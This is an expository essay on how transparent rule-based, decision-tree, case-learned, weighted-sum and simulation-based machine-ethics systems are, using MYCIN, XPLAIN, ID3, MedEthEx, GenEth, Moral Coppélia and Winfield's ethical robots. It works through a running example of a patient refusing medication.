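William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, built a program called GUIDON to teach students from MYCIN's rules, and found that the rules did not contain enough of what the experts knew. The best-known example in his *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule for a child whose infection might be fatal, but MYCIN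 could only apply the rule or print it.

The medication rules have the same weakness. If the nurse explains the facts and the patient is still afraid, the recommendation under rule 4 is to try again, even after the fifth attempt, because none of the five rules specifies when to stop. A person who knew why autonomy matters would see that repeated persuasion can become outside pressure that makes the patient's decision less autonomous.

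Clancey also found that conditions which looked alike served different purposes. One rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17. This check saves an unnecessary question, because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. It is not medical evidence, but in the trace it appears to have the same standing as the rule's other condition.

The order of MYCIN's questions could be misleading too. MYCIN tried rules for the same goal in numerical order, so its rule about alcoholism (number 535) came before its rule about steroids (number 543). The numbers reflected only the order in which the rules were entered, but someone following a consultation might suppose that alcoholism was the more important possibility.

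These findings are compatible with the claim that rule systems are fully visible, at least as a claim about their procedure. Given enough time, a reader with MYCIN's rules, their order and the engine's method could reproduce its steps by hand, but could do so without learning which steps mattered medically or why anyone believed the rules.

Experts cannot always readily explain the rules they use. Clancey reports that doctors often struggled to justify rules they believed and followed, and answered slowly and tentatively. A later reassessment, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), describes such justifications as design rationales produced after the fact. They help later readers interpret and improve a rule, but they do not prove it correct. A hospital's file of moral reasons deserves the same caution, especially one compiled after the rules are finished.

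### How XPLAIN tried to supply the reasons

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, William Swartout (1981) tried to capture the reasons behind a program while it was being made. He started from an existing program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. That program could translate its own code into English, but the result mixed medicine with bookkeeping. One explanation described how the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added a condition to a list, but not why the condition called for a smaller dose. Swartout compares this to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

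Swartout's system, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself and kept a record of how it did so. It started with two bodies of knowledge:

- The domain model contained causal facts. For instance, low potassium makes the heart more likely to develop a dangerous rhythm, and so does digitalis.
- The domain principles were general methods with their rationale. One principle was that if some finding in a patient worsens a drug's dangerous effect, the dose should be lower when that finding is present.

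XPLAIN matched the principle to the causal facts and produced specific instructions, such as reducing the dose when potassium is low. When a doctor later asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could use its record to explain the shared danger. It then gave a shorter answer about calcium, stating that the reasoning was the same.

A similar system for the medication case might contain the fact that a false belief about a drug can lead a patient to refuse something he would otherwise want. Its principle might be to correct a false belief before acting on a choice that depends on it. The nurse who asked "why?" would learn much more from this system than from rule 4.

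The principle would still need justification. Clancey observes that causal explanations can always go deeper, and that people stop when they reach something familiar. For example, most people who are told that tetracycline blackens teeth do not ask why black teeth are bad. Moral explanations are less likely to reach a point where people stop asking, because the patient may dispute the principle itself.

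Swartout also recorded what medical students and doctors asked while using the old program. They asked about its methods and its justifications, but one user did not know how to answer when the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing. Swartout sets aside questions about the meaning of terms, but these may be the most important ones for a nurse who has to decide whether a refusal is "fully autonomous".

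### Large rule sets, conflicts and priorities

Five rules are easy to check, but added rules can interact. In the digitalis program, low potassium and high calcium each called for a smaller dose, but the individual rules did not determine whether the doctor should reduce the dose once or twice for a patient who had both. Swartout explains that the answer depends on the medicine, and in this case both reductions were required.

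Words can also change their meaning as a rule set grows. In MYCIN, "significance" gradually came to mean both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. The same could happen to "harm" in an ethical system if one rule writer used it for physical injury and another included the distress of an argument with a nurse. Each rule would look sensible on its own. Clancey reports that reorganising MYCIN's rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them. A large rule set can still be fully visible, but in practice a clinician with one afternoon will check five rules more reliably than five hundred.

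When rules recommend incompatible actions, the system needs a way to choose. If it uses the first rule that applies, the order of the list is a moral decision that someone may have made without noticing. An explicit ranking is better. The policies that Dennis and Fisher describe rank every ethical principle by how wrong violating it would be, and allow ties.

A ranking has to be more detailed than one might expect. If respect for autonomy comes above preventing harm, an ETHAN-style system accepts every refusal in the medication case, because trying again always costs a point of autonomy. If preventing harm comes first, the system also presses the man who refuses for religious reasons. Neither order gives the right advice for both patients. The following ranking, from most to least serious, does so and agrees with rule 4 in every case:

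1. Pressing a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous.
2. Allowing harm, or denying a large benefit.
3. Pressing a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous.
4. Denying a smaller benefit.

The patient with the mistaken fear now gets another conversation, because trying again violates only the third concern, while accepting violates the second. A trace that listed only the recommendation and the winning concern would hide the conflict. The trace should also record the losing option, the concerns each option violated and the ranking that decided between them. MYCIN's history tree is a useful precedent because it kept the rules that failed and recorded the condition on which each one failed.

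## Following a decision through a decision tree or rules learned from cases

A program derived Rule 4 of the medication case from four cases that ethicists had judged, although the rule reads as if an ethicist wrote it. Learning from cases is attractive when experts agree about particular patients but cannot easily state the rule behind their agreement. It also saves time. Quinlan (1986) estimates in *Induction of Decision Trees* that interviewing specialists produces a few rules a day, while a complex task may need hundreds or thousands. A learned rule can be as readable as a written one, but nobody chose its wording, so anyone who wants to know why it takes that form has to examine the cases and the method that derived the rule from them.

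### How ID3 grows a tree

Quinlan's program ID3 builds a decision tree from cases that someone has already labelled with the correct answers. Eight past refusals can show how it works. Cases A to D are MedEthEx's training cases, reduced to yes or no, and the other four are invented.

| Case | Fully autonomous? | Harm? | Large benefit lost? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Antibiotic, refused on religious grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
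| B. Medicine for a passing virus, refused because of a false rumour | No | No | No | Accept |
| C. Chemotherapy, refused by a man who denies he has cancer | No | Yes | No | Try again |
| D. Surgery for a facial growth, refused out of depression | No | No | Yes | Try again |
| E. Insulin, refused in a state of confusion | No | Yes | Yes | Try again |
| F. Heart operation, refused in a panic | No | Yes | Yes | Try again |
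| G. Treatment to prolong life briefly, refused after long thought | Yes | Yes | No | Accept |
| H. Sleeping pill, refused by someone who dislikes feeling drowsy | Yes | No | No | Accept |

ID3 has to decide which question to put first. It measures how mixed the verdicts in a group are by their entropy, in bits. For a group with p cases of one verdict and n of the other, the entropy is:

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

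A group's entropy is 0 bits if all its cases have the same verdict and 1 bit if the two verdicts are evenly split. The eight cases are split four and four, so their entropy starts at 1 bit. For each possible question, ID3 calculates the average entropy of the groups the question would create, weighted by their size. The question's information gain is the starting entropy minus this average.

Splitting on autonomy puts three fully autonomous refusals in one group. All three have the verdict "accept", so the group's entropy is 0. The other five cases contain four "try again" and one "accept", an entropy of 0.72. The weighted average is 5/8 × 0.72, or 0.45, so the gain is about 0.55 bits. Splitting on harm gains only about 0.05 bits, because the five cases with harm divide three to two and the three without harm divide one to two. Splitting on benefit gains 0.19 bits.

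Autonomy therefore becomes the first question in the tree. Two of the patients who faced harm had made fully autonomous refusals, so harm alone predicts the verdict poorly and gets a low score. The score does not measure how much harm matters morally, though a reader who saw only the ranking might think it did.

ID3 then repeats the calculation on the five cases that still have mixed verdicts. Harm and benefit now tie at 0.32 bits, and a program has to break the tie somehow, for instance by taking whichever column comes first. If it takes harm, the finished tree is:

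```
Is the refusal fully autonomous?
  yes → accept
  no  → Would accepting it allow harm?
          yes → try again
          no  → Would a large benefit be lost?
                  yes → try again
                  no  → accept
```

This agrees with rule 4 for every combination of answers. But ID3 looks only one question ahead, and Quinlan warns that it may miss a better tree. In *A New Architecture for Making Moral Agents*, Azad-Manjiri (2014) applied C4.5, a later program by Quinlan, to the same kind of medical dilemma and reported that the resulting agent learned well.

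### Reading one decision off the tree

The patient's refusal is not fully autonomous because it is based on a mistaken fear, and accepting it would allow harm, so the tree's recommendation is to try again. A nurse can check the decision trace in seconds because it consists of two questions and their answers.

If the tie had gone the other way, the second question would have been about benefit. Neither his recommendation nor any other patient's would change, but his trace would not mention the danger to his life. Both traces would be faithful, but the reason his family heard would depend on the order of two columns in a table.

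The trace would be more useful if it also listed the past cases that ended at the same point. For this patient they are C, E and F, and a doctor can judge whether the patient resembles them. The list would also help reveal situations that no past case covers. For example, none of the eight cases combines a fully autonomous refusal with a large lost benefit and no harm, but the tree still answers "accept" for that combination. The questions and answers alone would not show that this answer had no precedent.

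The record should also show which answers were missing, because a program can reach a decision without them. In Quinlan's preferred method, a case with an unknown answer goes down every branch, and each branch is weighted by the share of past cases that took it. Suppose the nurse leaves harm blank for a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous and who would lose only a small benefit. Three of the five relevant cases involved harm, so "try again" wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The logic program with defaults would have accepted this patient's refusal, because it treated the blank as "no harm".

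Errors in the attributes recorded for a case can do more damage to a decision tree than errors in the verdicts. Quinlan added noise to a set of 551 chess positions, each with 39 attributes, and grew trees from it. The trees had an error rate of 2.6% with 5% noise in the verdicts, and 11.9% with 5% noise in all the attributes. He also found that at higher noise levels, a tree grown from clean data did worse on noisy cases than a tree grown from similarly noisy data. A tree grown from cases that ethicists had plenty of time to score may therefore work poorly for a nurse who has to score cases in a hurry.

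### Inductive logic programming in MedEthEx

MedEthEx learned its principle by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It had to learn the relation "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another.

Anderson and colleagues represent each case by subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. In case A, accepting the refusal scores 4 lower than trying again on harm avoided, 4 lower on benefit and 3 higher on autonomy, which gives the positive example (−4, −4, +3). Swapping the actions gives the negative example (+4, +4, −3). The program learned four clauses from four such pairs, and each clause sets a minimum for every difference. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in any one clause.

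| Clause | Harm avoided | Benefit | Autonomy | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | At least +3 | Case A |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 | Case B |
| 3 | At least +1 | Any | At least −2 | Case C |
| 4 | Any | At least +3 | At least −2 | Case D |

The dilemma has 18 possible cases on MedEthEx's scales. The clauses settle all of them, with "accept" in 11 and "try again" in seven.

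In the medication case, if the nurse enters +1 for autonomy, trying again scores 4 higher on harm avoided, 4 higher on benefit and 2 lower on autonomy, which satisfies clause 3. The explanation can cite the clause and the case it came from, that of the man who had convinced himself that he did not have cancer. The family can dispute the precedent. They might accept that both men held a false belief but object that chemotherapy offered a few more months while the antibiotic offers a cure. Clause 4 is also satisfied, so a full explanation would also cite the case of the patient with the facial growth.

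The clauses differ slightly from the plain-English principle, under which any harm is enough to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous. Suppose a nurse scores accepting the refusal at −1 on harm avoided and trying again at 0, because she doubts that more talk would prevent anything, and she sees no difference in benefit. Accepting now meets clause 2 and trying again meets clause 3, so each action supersedes the other. None of the 18 cases has such scores, because in all of them the harm that one action allows is harm that the other prevents. Anderson and colleagues let clauses apply beyond the cases they came from until a contrary case turns up. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a certifier should check the clauses rather than the English summary.

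### GenEth and its test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson (2014) turned this approach into GenEth, a general tool for ethicists. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features and their degrees, and picks the better action. GenEth starts from a principle so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other. It raises the minimums until the principle excludes the wrong answers, and adds a clause whenever this would also exclude a right one.

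One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver in control. This produces a principle with a single condition, about respect for the driver's autonomy. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. This adds a clause about staying in lane. After six cases, the principle has five clauses. One of them lets the car take control from a speeding driver, but not if this would put someone at greater risk, as it might when the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital.

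When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, Quinlan calls the attributes "inadequate". His version of ID3 for noisy data adopts the majority verdict. GenEth instead requires the ethicist to find a feature that distinguishes the cases or to use a finer scale, which is usually the better response in ethics. For example, a patient who is still afraid after a fifth conversation has the same three scores as he had after the first. If the verdict changes to "accept" after the fifth, ID3 would treat it as noise, whereas GenEth would lead the ethicist to add the missing feature, how often the staff have already tried.

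GenEth keeps the links between clauses and cases, so a reader can check them and find an error in the paper. The text matches the lane-changing driver to the fourth clause and an ordinary speeding driver to the fifth, but the printed numbers show the reverse. More seriously, the clause about staying in lane has no condition about harm. If a driver swerves out of lane to avoid a pedestrian, that clause favours taking control to steer back, another clause favours leaving the driver alone, and the principle ranks the two actions as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything such a car might face.

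Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions to test GenEth's principles. The questions covered reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88%. A majority agreed with it on every question.

One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed with the system every time. Without those answers, the rate of agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the most sceptical ethicist agreed on only 75% of the questions. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which the principles are guaranteed to reproduce. On those questions, the test measures whether other ethicists share the verdicts the system learned from, not how well it handles new cases. The test also compares only answers, so an ethicist could agree with the system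 for different reasons.

The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about whether to accept a refusal or try again, which is the choice in the medication case. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines are unlikely to work in this domain because it is too sensitive. They also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

### Bendel's annotated trees

Decision trees and rules learned from cases don't include the moral reasons for their questions. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Oliver Bendel proposes adding these reasons as annotations. The designer picks one task for a machine, lists the actions it could end with, and works back and forth between questions and assumptions until they fit. The designer must include moral annotations and can add others about cost or operational safety.

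Bendel's main example is a car that brakes for animals. The first question is whether an object is in the lane less than 40 metres ahead. If it is a human being, the car makes an emergency stop. If it is an animal, the response depends on its size and species, with special consideration for rare ones. The car does not brake for insects, because it would then hardly move in summer. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) applies the same method to a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. It does not need to protect cats, which are too big to suck up.

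The annotations can go into the vacuum cleaner's manual, so that buyers can see its moral assumptions before they buy it. Bendel does not require those assumptions to be widely shared, since people who want a vacuum cleaner that sucks up spiders can buy a different one. This works for household goods, but a hospital patient does not choose the machine adviser, so people other than the buyer also need to agree with its annotations.

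Bendel's rule ensures that a written reason exists, but not that it is a good one. The annotations don't affect how the machine runs, so a programmer could change a question and leave its old reason in place, as with the descriptions in Arkin's governor. Bendel concedes that a diagram has little room for detailed reasoning and that designers may apply a layman's idea of ethics.

A further difficulty with annotating a grown tree is that the reasons are added after the algorithm has chosen the questions. An ethicist could write beside the first question of the medication tree that a choice based on a false belief may not be what the patient really wants. That is a good reason to ask about autonomy, but ID3 put the question there because it gained 0.55 bits of information. The annotation can show at most that the question is defensible, whereas in Bendel's trees the reason can shape the question.

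### Trees too large to recognise

The medication tree has three questions, but Quinlan describes a chess problem that needed a tree of about 150 nodes for 715 positions. Any single decision in such a tree may still have a short trace that the nurse and the patient can follow almost as easily. The certifier has a much harder task, because judging the whole procedure means reading every branch. Quinlan reports that experts shown trees for their own subject often recognise little in them. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how much of a tree ordinary readers can follow.

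A smaller tree is not always easier to understand. A group working on medical diagnosis changed the method so that every question had only two answers, each of which could combine several values. Their trees became smaller and more accurate, but people found them harder to understand because the groupings made no sense.

Dividing the problem into smaller trees is more promising. Quinlan describes work by Alen Shapiro that replaced one large, opaque tree with a hierarchy of nine small ones, each of which made sense to an expert. In the medication case, "Is the refusal fully autonomous?" could have its own small tree, much like the questions in MedEthEx's interface.

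### Trees that change when the cases change

The shape of a readable tree may depend on very few cases. In an example from Quinlan, a tree of eight nodes classifies 14 cases correctly. If the verdict on one case changes, the smallest correct tree has 12 nodes.

Changing one verdict can remove questions from the medication tree. Another ethicist might reasonably think that the doctor in case B should correct the false rumour, even though the medicine would do little good. If the verdict on case B becomes "try again", autonomy alone separates all eight cases, so harm and benefit disappear from the tree. The new tree is even easier to read than the old one, but staff following it would have to press every patient whose refusal was not fully autonomous, however trivial the treatment.

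Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, treats the verdicts in a data set as one of several equally plausible sets. The resulting variation in a prediction has two parts. One is noise within a leaf (the end point of a branch), which shrinks as the leaf gains cases, and the other comes from changes in the tree's structure. In credit-risk data, the structural part was usually larger, and in some data sets it was more than 15 times as large.

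A method that uses chance can grow different trees from the same cases. ID3, for example, begins with a random subset of the cases. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, studied trees that recommend choices in software engineering, such as how to configure a program. They reran the same analysis 20 times on each of 127 data sets and counted how often the runs gave similar predictions. With default settings, the predictions were similar in 364 of 12,700 test cases. Better settings raised the number to 1,740, or only 13.7%. They grew these trees from between 10 and 200 labelled examples, and a panel of ethicists is unlikely to supply many more.

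Rayegan and colleagues also found that the better settings left the trees' structures as varied as before. They conclude that the goal is consistent recommendations and that varied structures must be accepted. That seems right for tuning software, but it is less satisfactory in a hospital, where the explanation a patient hears comes from the tree's structure.

A hospital can at least measure the problem by changing each doubtful verdict in turn and growing the tree again. A person can then decide for any patient whose recommendation changes. When Cavus tested a similar policy of withholding unstable predictions, recall, the share of relevant cases that a model catches, rose from 92% to 100% in the most stable group. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every small tree that fits a data set almost as well as the best one. An ethics committee could then choose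 among these trees on moral grounds instead of accepting the first one the program found.

### Forests

The usual remedy for unstable trees is to grow many of them, each from a different sample of the cases, and combine their predictions by vote. The predictions of such a forest are normally more stable than those of a single tree.

A forest of decision trees can technically be inspected in full, because anyone could follow the patient through every tree and count the votes. With 500 trees and ten questions in each, that means 5,000 answers for one patient, many of them about the same few facts, with slightly different thresholds. The count would be correct, but a nurse could not draw a single line of reasoning from it to give the patient.

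One response is to build a single tree that represents the forest. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) found that these representative trees were almost always the same size as ordinary ones and that their predictions varied less overall. If the representative tree makes the decisions, the hospital gains some stability and keeps a short trace. If the forest still decides, the tree is only an approximation, like a tree fitted to imitate a neural network, and its trace may show a reason that played no part in the forest's vote.

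### Questions that stand in for other questions

Information gain is high for any question that separates the verdicts, whether or not the question is morally relevant. It is also biased toward attributes with many values. Quinlan reports a medical problem in which the method chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists thought other attributes mattered more. In the eight refusals, the patient's record number would have a gain of one full bit, because every case has its own number, and it would replace autonomy at the top of the tree.

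Quinlan corrects for this by dividing the gain by the information in the answer itself. A record number that distinguishes eight patients carries 3 bits, so its ratio is 0.33. Autonomy has a ratio of about 0.58, so it ranks first again.

The remedy does not help when a yes-or-no question happens to match the verdicts. Suppose the four patients whom staff should have tried again to persuade were also the only four who needed an interpreter. Asking whether the patient needed an interpreter would then gain 1 bit, with a gain ratio of 1, so it would be the only question in the tree. Anyone inspecting the tree could see that question, but it is harder to notice that a question stands in for another trait when it seems harmless, as when a mortgage program rejects people by address and the address reveals their race.

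### Verdicts without recorded reasons

Every method in this section treats the verdict on a past case as a fact. Anderson and colleagues gave a reason for each verdict in their paper, but the program received only the scores and the preferred action, so the clauses it learned don't include those reasons.

A hospital's own records would usually make a worse training set. Quinlan distinguishes training sets that an expert has put together for teaching from those taken from an existing database. A database of past refusals shows what the staff did, which may have depended on how busy the ward was. A tree grown from it would reproduce their habits as ethical advice, while still giving short, accurate traces. To prevent this, the hospital's signed file of justifications needs an entry for every case in the training set, not just one for the whole set. Those entries are much easier to write while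 the people who gave the verdicts are still there to ask.

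## What heuristics, scoring and search leave out of view

The rules and trees for the medication case choose between two actions that somebody listed in advance. A nurse has more choices. She could ask the patient's own doctor to talk to him, invite his daughter to visit or wait until he has slept, and she could do several of these things in any order. A system that had to find the best plan by itself would need to predict the outcome of every possible plan, and there are usually too many to check.

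### Why ethical systems take shortcuts

If the nurse could either do or skip each of 30 actions, there would be more than a billion possible plans, even ignoring the order of the steps. A program that examined one plan a second would need 34 years to examine them all.

Scoring the 30 steps one at a time would take half a minute, but it would miss how they affect one another. A talk with his doctor or a visit from his daughter might help the patient, but if both happened in one afternoon, he might feel that they were working together against him.

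Consequences also have no natural end. A patient who felt bullied might recover from the infection and then avoid hospitals for the rest of his life. Whoever builds the system has to decide how far ahead it looks.

A program that uses heuristics may reduce a situation to a few weighted scores, consider only a few options, simulate a short stretch of the future or look up a similar case. A reader can often follow every step it takes. But a decision trace lists what the program did, so it usually omits anything the heuristic skipped.

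### The medication case as a weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies an option's score on each duty by the weight of that duty and adds the results. Suppose that harm avoided and benefit each have a weight of 1. The recommendation then depends on the weight of autonomy:

| Weight of autonomy | Try again | Accept the refusal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 2 − (1 × 2) = 2 | −2 − 2 + (2 × 2) = 0 | Try again |
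| 3 | 2 + 2 − (1 × 3) = 1 | −2 − 2 + (2 × 3) = 2 | Accept |

The advice changes at a weight of about 2.67. A clinician can check all of this by hand, so the procedure is fully visible, but the arithmetic doesn't show why autonomy should have a weight of 3.

Ranking the duties does not determine their weights. In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues describe a medical-ethics program that uses a weighted sum. They rank its four principles, from least to most important, as justice, beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy. An ethics committee could agree that autonomy matters most and still be unable to decide whether its weight should be 2 or 3.

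Past verdicts can narrow the choice of weight. The table gives the scores for the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds. The right advice is to accept his refusal, which requires a weight above 2.67 for autonomy. For the man with the mistaken fear, a careful nurse enters an autonomy score of +1 for accepting the refusal, and trying again then scores higher at any weight below 4. A weight of 3 therefore gives the right advice for both men.

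It fails for a third patient, whose refusal is not fully autonomous and who faces a smaller danger. Suppose that trying again scores +1 on harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and that accepting scores the opposite on each. Rule 4 recommends trying again because harm would follow. The weighted sum gives the same answer only if autonomy has a weight below 2, which rules out the weight needed for the religious patient. Changing the weights of harm and benefit doesn't help, because each option's harm score equals its benefit score for these patients, so only the combined weight of the two duties matters.

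No weighted sum can therefore match rule 4 for all three patients, because the rule upholds a fully autonomous refusal however great the danger, whereas in a sum enough danger can always outweigh autonomy. Whoever decided to add the scores made a moral choice that is not shown in the list of weights.

### Six numbers behind one autonomy score

Moral Coppélia calculates a patient's autonomy from six quantities, each between 0 and 1. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice, and the program calculates it by multiplying information, cognitive functioning and reflection. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference, which the program calculates as a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. It then multiplies positive and negative autonomy to get the patient's overall autonomy.

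This makes part of the encoding visible. The man with the mistaken fear might score 1 for cognitive functioning, 0.8 for reflection and only 0.2 for information, which gives a positive autonomy of 0.16. If nobody is interfering with him, his overall autonomy is also 0.16. A doctor who reads the six numbers can see that the problem is the man's belief about the drug, which a single +1 would not show.

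The multiplication is harder to defend. Pontier and colleagues argue that each element is useless without the others, so a zero for any of them should bring the total to zero. Information, for example, does not help someone who cannot think about it. But taking the lowest score would also give zero, so this argument is no reason to prefer one method over the other. The two methods can give very different results. A patient who scores 0.8 on everything has an autonomy of 0.8 by the lowest-score method (if the weights for negative autonomy add up to 1) and about 0.41 by multiplication.

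Pontier and colleagues also fitted parameters to data. They added emotion and personality to the model and tuned it on half of the responses of 153 participants in a criminal justice experiment. It predicted the other half better than its separate parts did. This is a sensible way to forecast behaviour, but a hospital would want a better reason for choosing a weight than that people act as if they accepted it.

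### An option that the search never scored

Suppose the nurse could also ask the patient's own doctor to talk to him. This option scores +2 on harm avoided, +1 on benefit and +1 on autonomy, because the patient trusts the doctor and can ask questions of someone who knows him.

| Option | Total, autonomy weighted 2 | Total, autonomy weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | 2 | 1 |
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 2 |
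| Ask his own doctor | 5 | 6 |

Asking the doctor scores highest at any autonomy weight between 0.5 and 7, so the committee's disagreement over whether the weight should be 2 or 3 no longer affects this patient. Its members might have used the time they spent on it to think of more options.

A search limited to the first two options never scores the third, which involves the doctor. Its trace contains two options, six scores, three weights and a correct total. A clinician who follows the steps by hand gets the same recommendation as the system, and nothing in the record shows that an option was left out.

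The order of the options can have a similar effect. To save time, a program might stop at the first option whose total passes a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 and autonomy weighted 2, if "try again" came first in the list and the doctor second, the program would stop at "try again" without reaching the doctor.

Peterson (2024), in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every answer to an ethical dilemma sacrifices something, so the important thing is to know what is sacrificed and why, after properly evaluating all the options. By that standard, the two-option trace cannot justify the nurse's choice. It shows only a choice between the patient's safety and his autonomy, when asking his doctor would have served both.

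### Robots that simulate consequences

The scores depend on forecasts. Trying again scores +2 on harm avoided and +2 on benefit only if it works. If it fails, it scores −2 on each, the same as accepting the patient's refusal. Let p be the chance that another conversation persuades him. With autonomy weighted 2, the expected total for trying again is 8p − 6, against 0 for accepting, so trying again scores higher only if p is above 0.75. Two nurses with the same ethics could disagree about p, but the original table has no place to record p.

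Some robots forecast explicitly, by simulating each action before they take it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built one that would sometimes risk its own safety to protect a second robot, which stood in for a human. According to Dennis and colleagues, the first robot scored each action by a weighted sum of four factors: how near it would get to its goal, whether it would be in danger, whether a "human" would be in danger, and how close it would come to the "humans".

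*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that that robot evaluated every action on a grid covering its surroundings, while a later one sampled only a few. To verify the first robot, researchers replaced its weighted sum of numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. Their proof applies to the weighted sum only if the comparisons always lead to the same choices.

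Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, describe the later robot, a small humanoid that follows Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The laws put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. About once a second, it goes through these steps:

1. The robot's controller works out from the direction of the "human's" gaze which of two tables it is walking to.
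2. The controller lists up to five places where the robot could go: the two tables and three points along the "human's" predicted path. It drops any place that the robot could not reach before the "human".
3. A separate Ethical Layer simulates a walk to each remaining place. It assumes that both robots walk in straight lines and stop if they come within half a metre of each other.
4. The layer converts each robot's predicted final distance from the danger, d, into a safety value between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).
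5. The layer combines the results into one number. If the "human's" safety is 0.75 or less, that value is the whole score. If it is higher, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys any order.
6. The layer imposes the best option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, so that noise does not make the robot keep changing its mind.

In four experiments with the same code, the robot avoided a dangerous spot when nobody needed it there, but went to one when ordered to. It also intercepted a "human" who was heading for danger, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the "human" got. When it was ordered to go elsewhere, it intercepted the "human" before carrying out the order.

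A patient reader could check one of these cycles with a ruler and a calculator, but the settings are harder to assess. The formula puts safety at 0.75 at a distance of about 36 centimetres, and a "human" who ends up even slightly closer than that counts as endangered. Vanderelst and Winfield write that they chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily and that other values give qualitatively similar results. That is plausible for two robots and two tables. But changing the 0.25 to 0.5 would move the cutoff to about 61 centimetres, which could change whom the robot rescues in a more crowded room.

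The list of options is also easy to overlook. The controller draws it up and removes unreachable places before passing it to the Ethical Layer, so a log kept only by the Ethical Layer would omit them. For the rescue experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield show the four places the robot evaluated in a figure and mention in the caption that the controller had discarded a fifth. Hospital systems would do well to report discarded options too.

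The robots could speak and recognise speech, and the experimenters used speech for the orders. But every option was a place to walk to, so no log would contain a warning shout. Vanderelst and Winfield defend a short list of options partly by citing research which suggests that people consider only two or three strategies at a time. This helps explain why a short list is practical for a robot that has to react quickly, but the nurse's system has minutes to respond.

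A more realistic simulation would probably predict better but be harder to follow. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of the human to be the most challenging part, though they think it only needs to be as complex as the robot's job. They mention a nursing robot, RIBA, that uses a model of the body to estimate how comfortable a person is while being lifted. Predicting whether a frightened man will change his mind is a much less mechanical problem, and in practice it might be possible to inspect only part of a simulator that attempted it.

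Nallur notes that a robot that simulates its choices may also set itself new goals to prevent harm, and then more if the world changes while it pursues them. An investigator who wants to know why the robot ended up in a particular place may need the records of many cycles. Nallur adds that testing whether such a robot's ethical sense is correct takes careful, expensive experiments.

### Retrieving similar cases

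Another shortcut is to look for precedents instead of predicting consequences. Two programs from the 1990s and early 2000s do this without recommending an action. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) introduced Truth-Teller, which compares two dilemmas about telling the truth and describes their important similarities and differences. SIROCCO takes one dilemma and retrieves past cases and ethical principles that may be relevant to it.

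McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that principles are too abstract to apply to facts by deduction, but that experts who explain their conclusions often link a principle to particular facts. A collection of such links shows what the principle means in practice. McLaren built SIROCCO on this idea, using a large set of professional ethics cases, and tested it against a version without the links. The links helped SIROCCO predict which principles and cases were relevant, and it also did better than a program that searched the full text.

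A text search of the eight past refusals that produced the decision tree can mislead. A search for "antibiotic" finds case A, the religious refusal, and a search for false beliefs about a medicine finds case B, the rumour about the drug for a passing virus. The verdict in both was to accept. If the program instead counts matching answers about autonomy, harm and benefit, the closest cases are E and F, which match the patient on all three and where the verdict was to try again.

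The nurse can read the retrieved cases, but she cannot judge the ones the program left out. If the screen shows only the best two matches, she sees E and F and might conclude that the precedents all agree. Case A, which has the opposite verdict, is one of three tied for third place. It is also the most useful case for her to read, because it differs from her patient's case only in whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

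A retrieval system should therefore show the closest case with the opposite verdict, however low it ranks, and compare it with the present case, as Truth-Teller does. The nurse would then know which of her answers to recheck.

### Choices that the system did not make

The weight of 3, the 36-centimetre line and the two-case limit are technical settings, and each can change whom a system helps. Peterson and Broersen (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Explainable Ethical AI*, studied such choices with computer simulations based on an example from the machine ethics literature. They argue that nobody can explain value-laden technical choices as the system's decisions, because these choices are part of its implementation.

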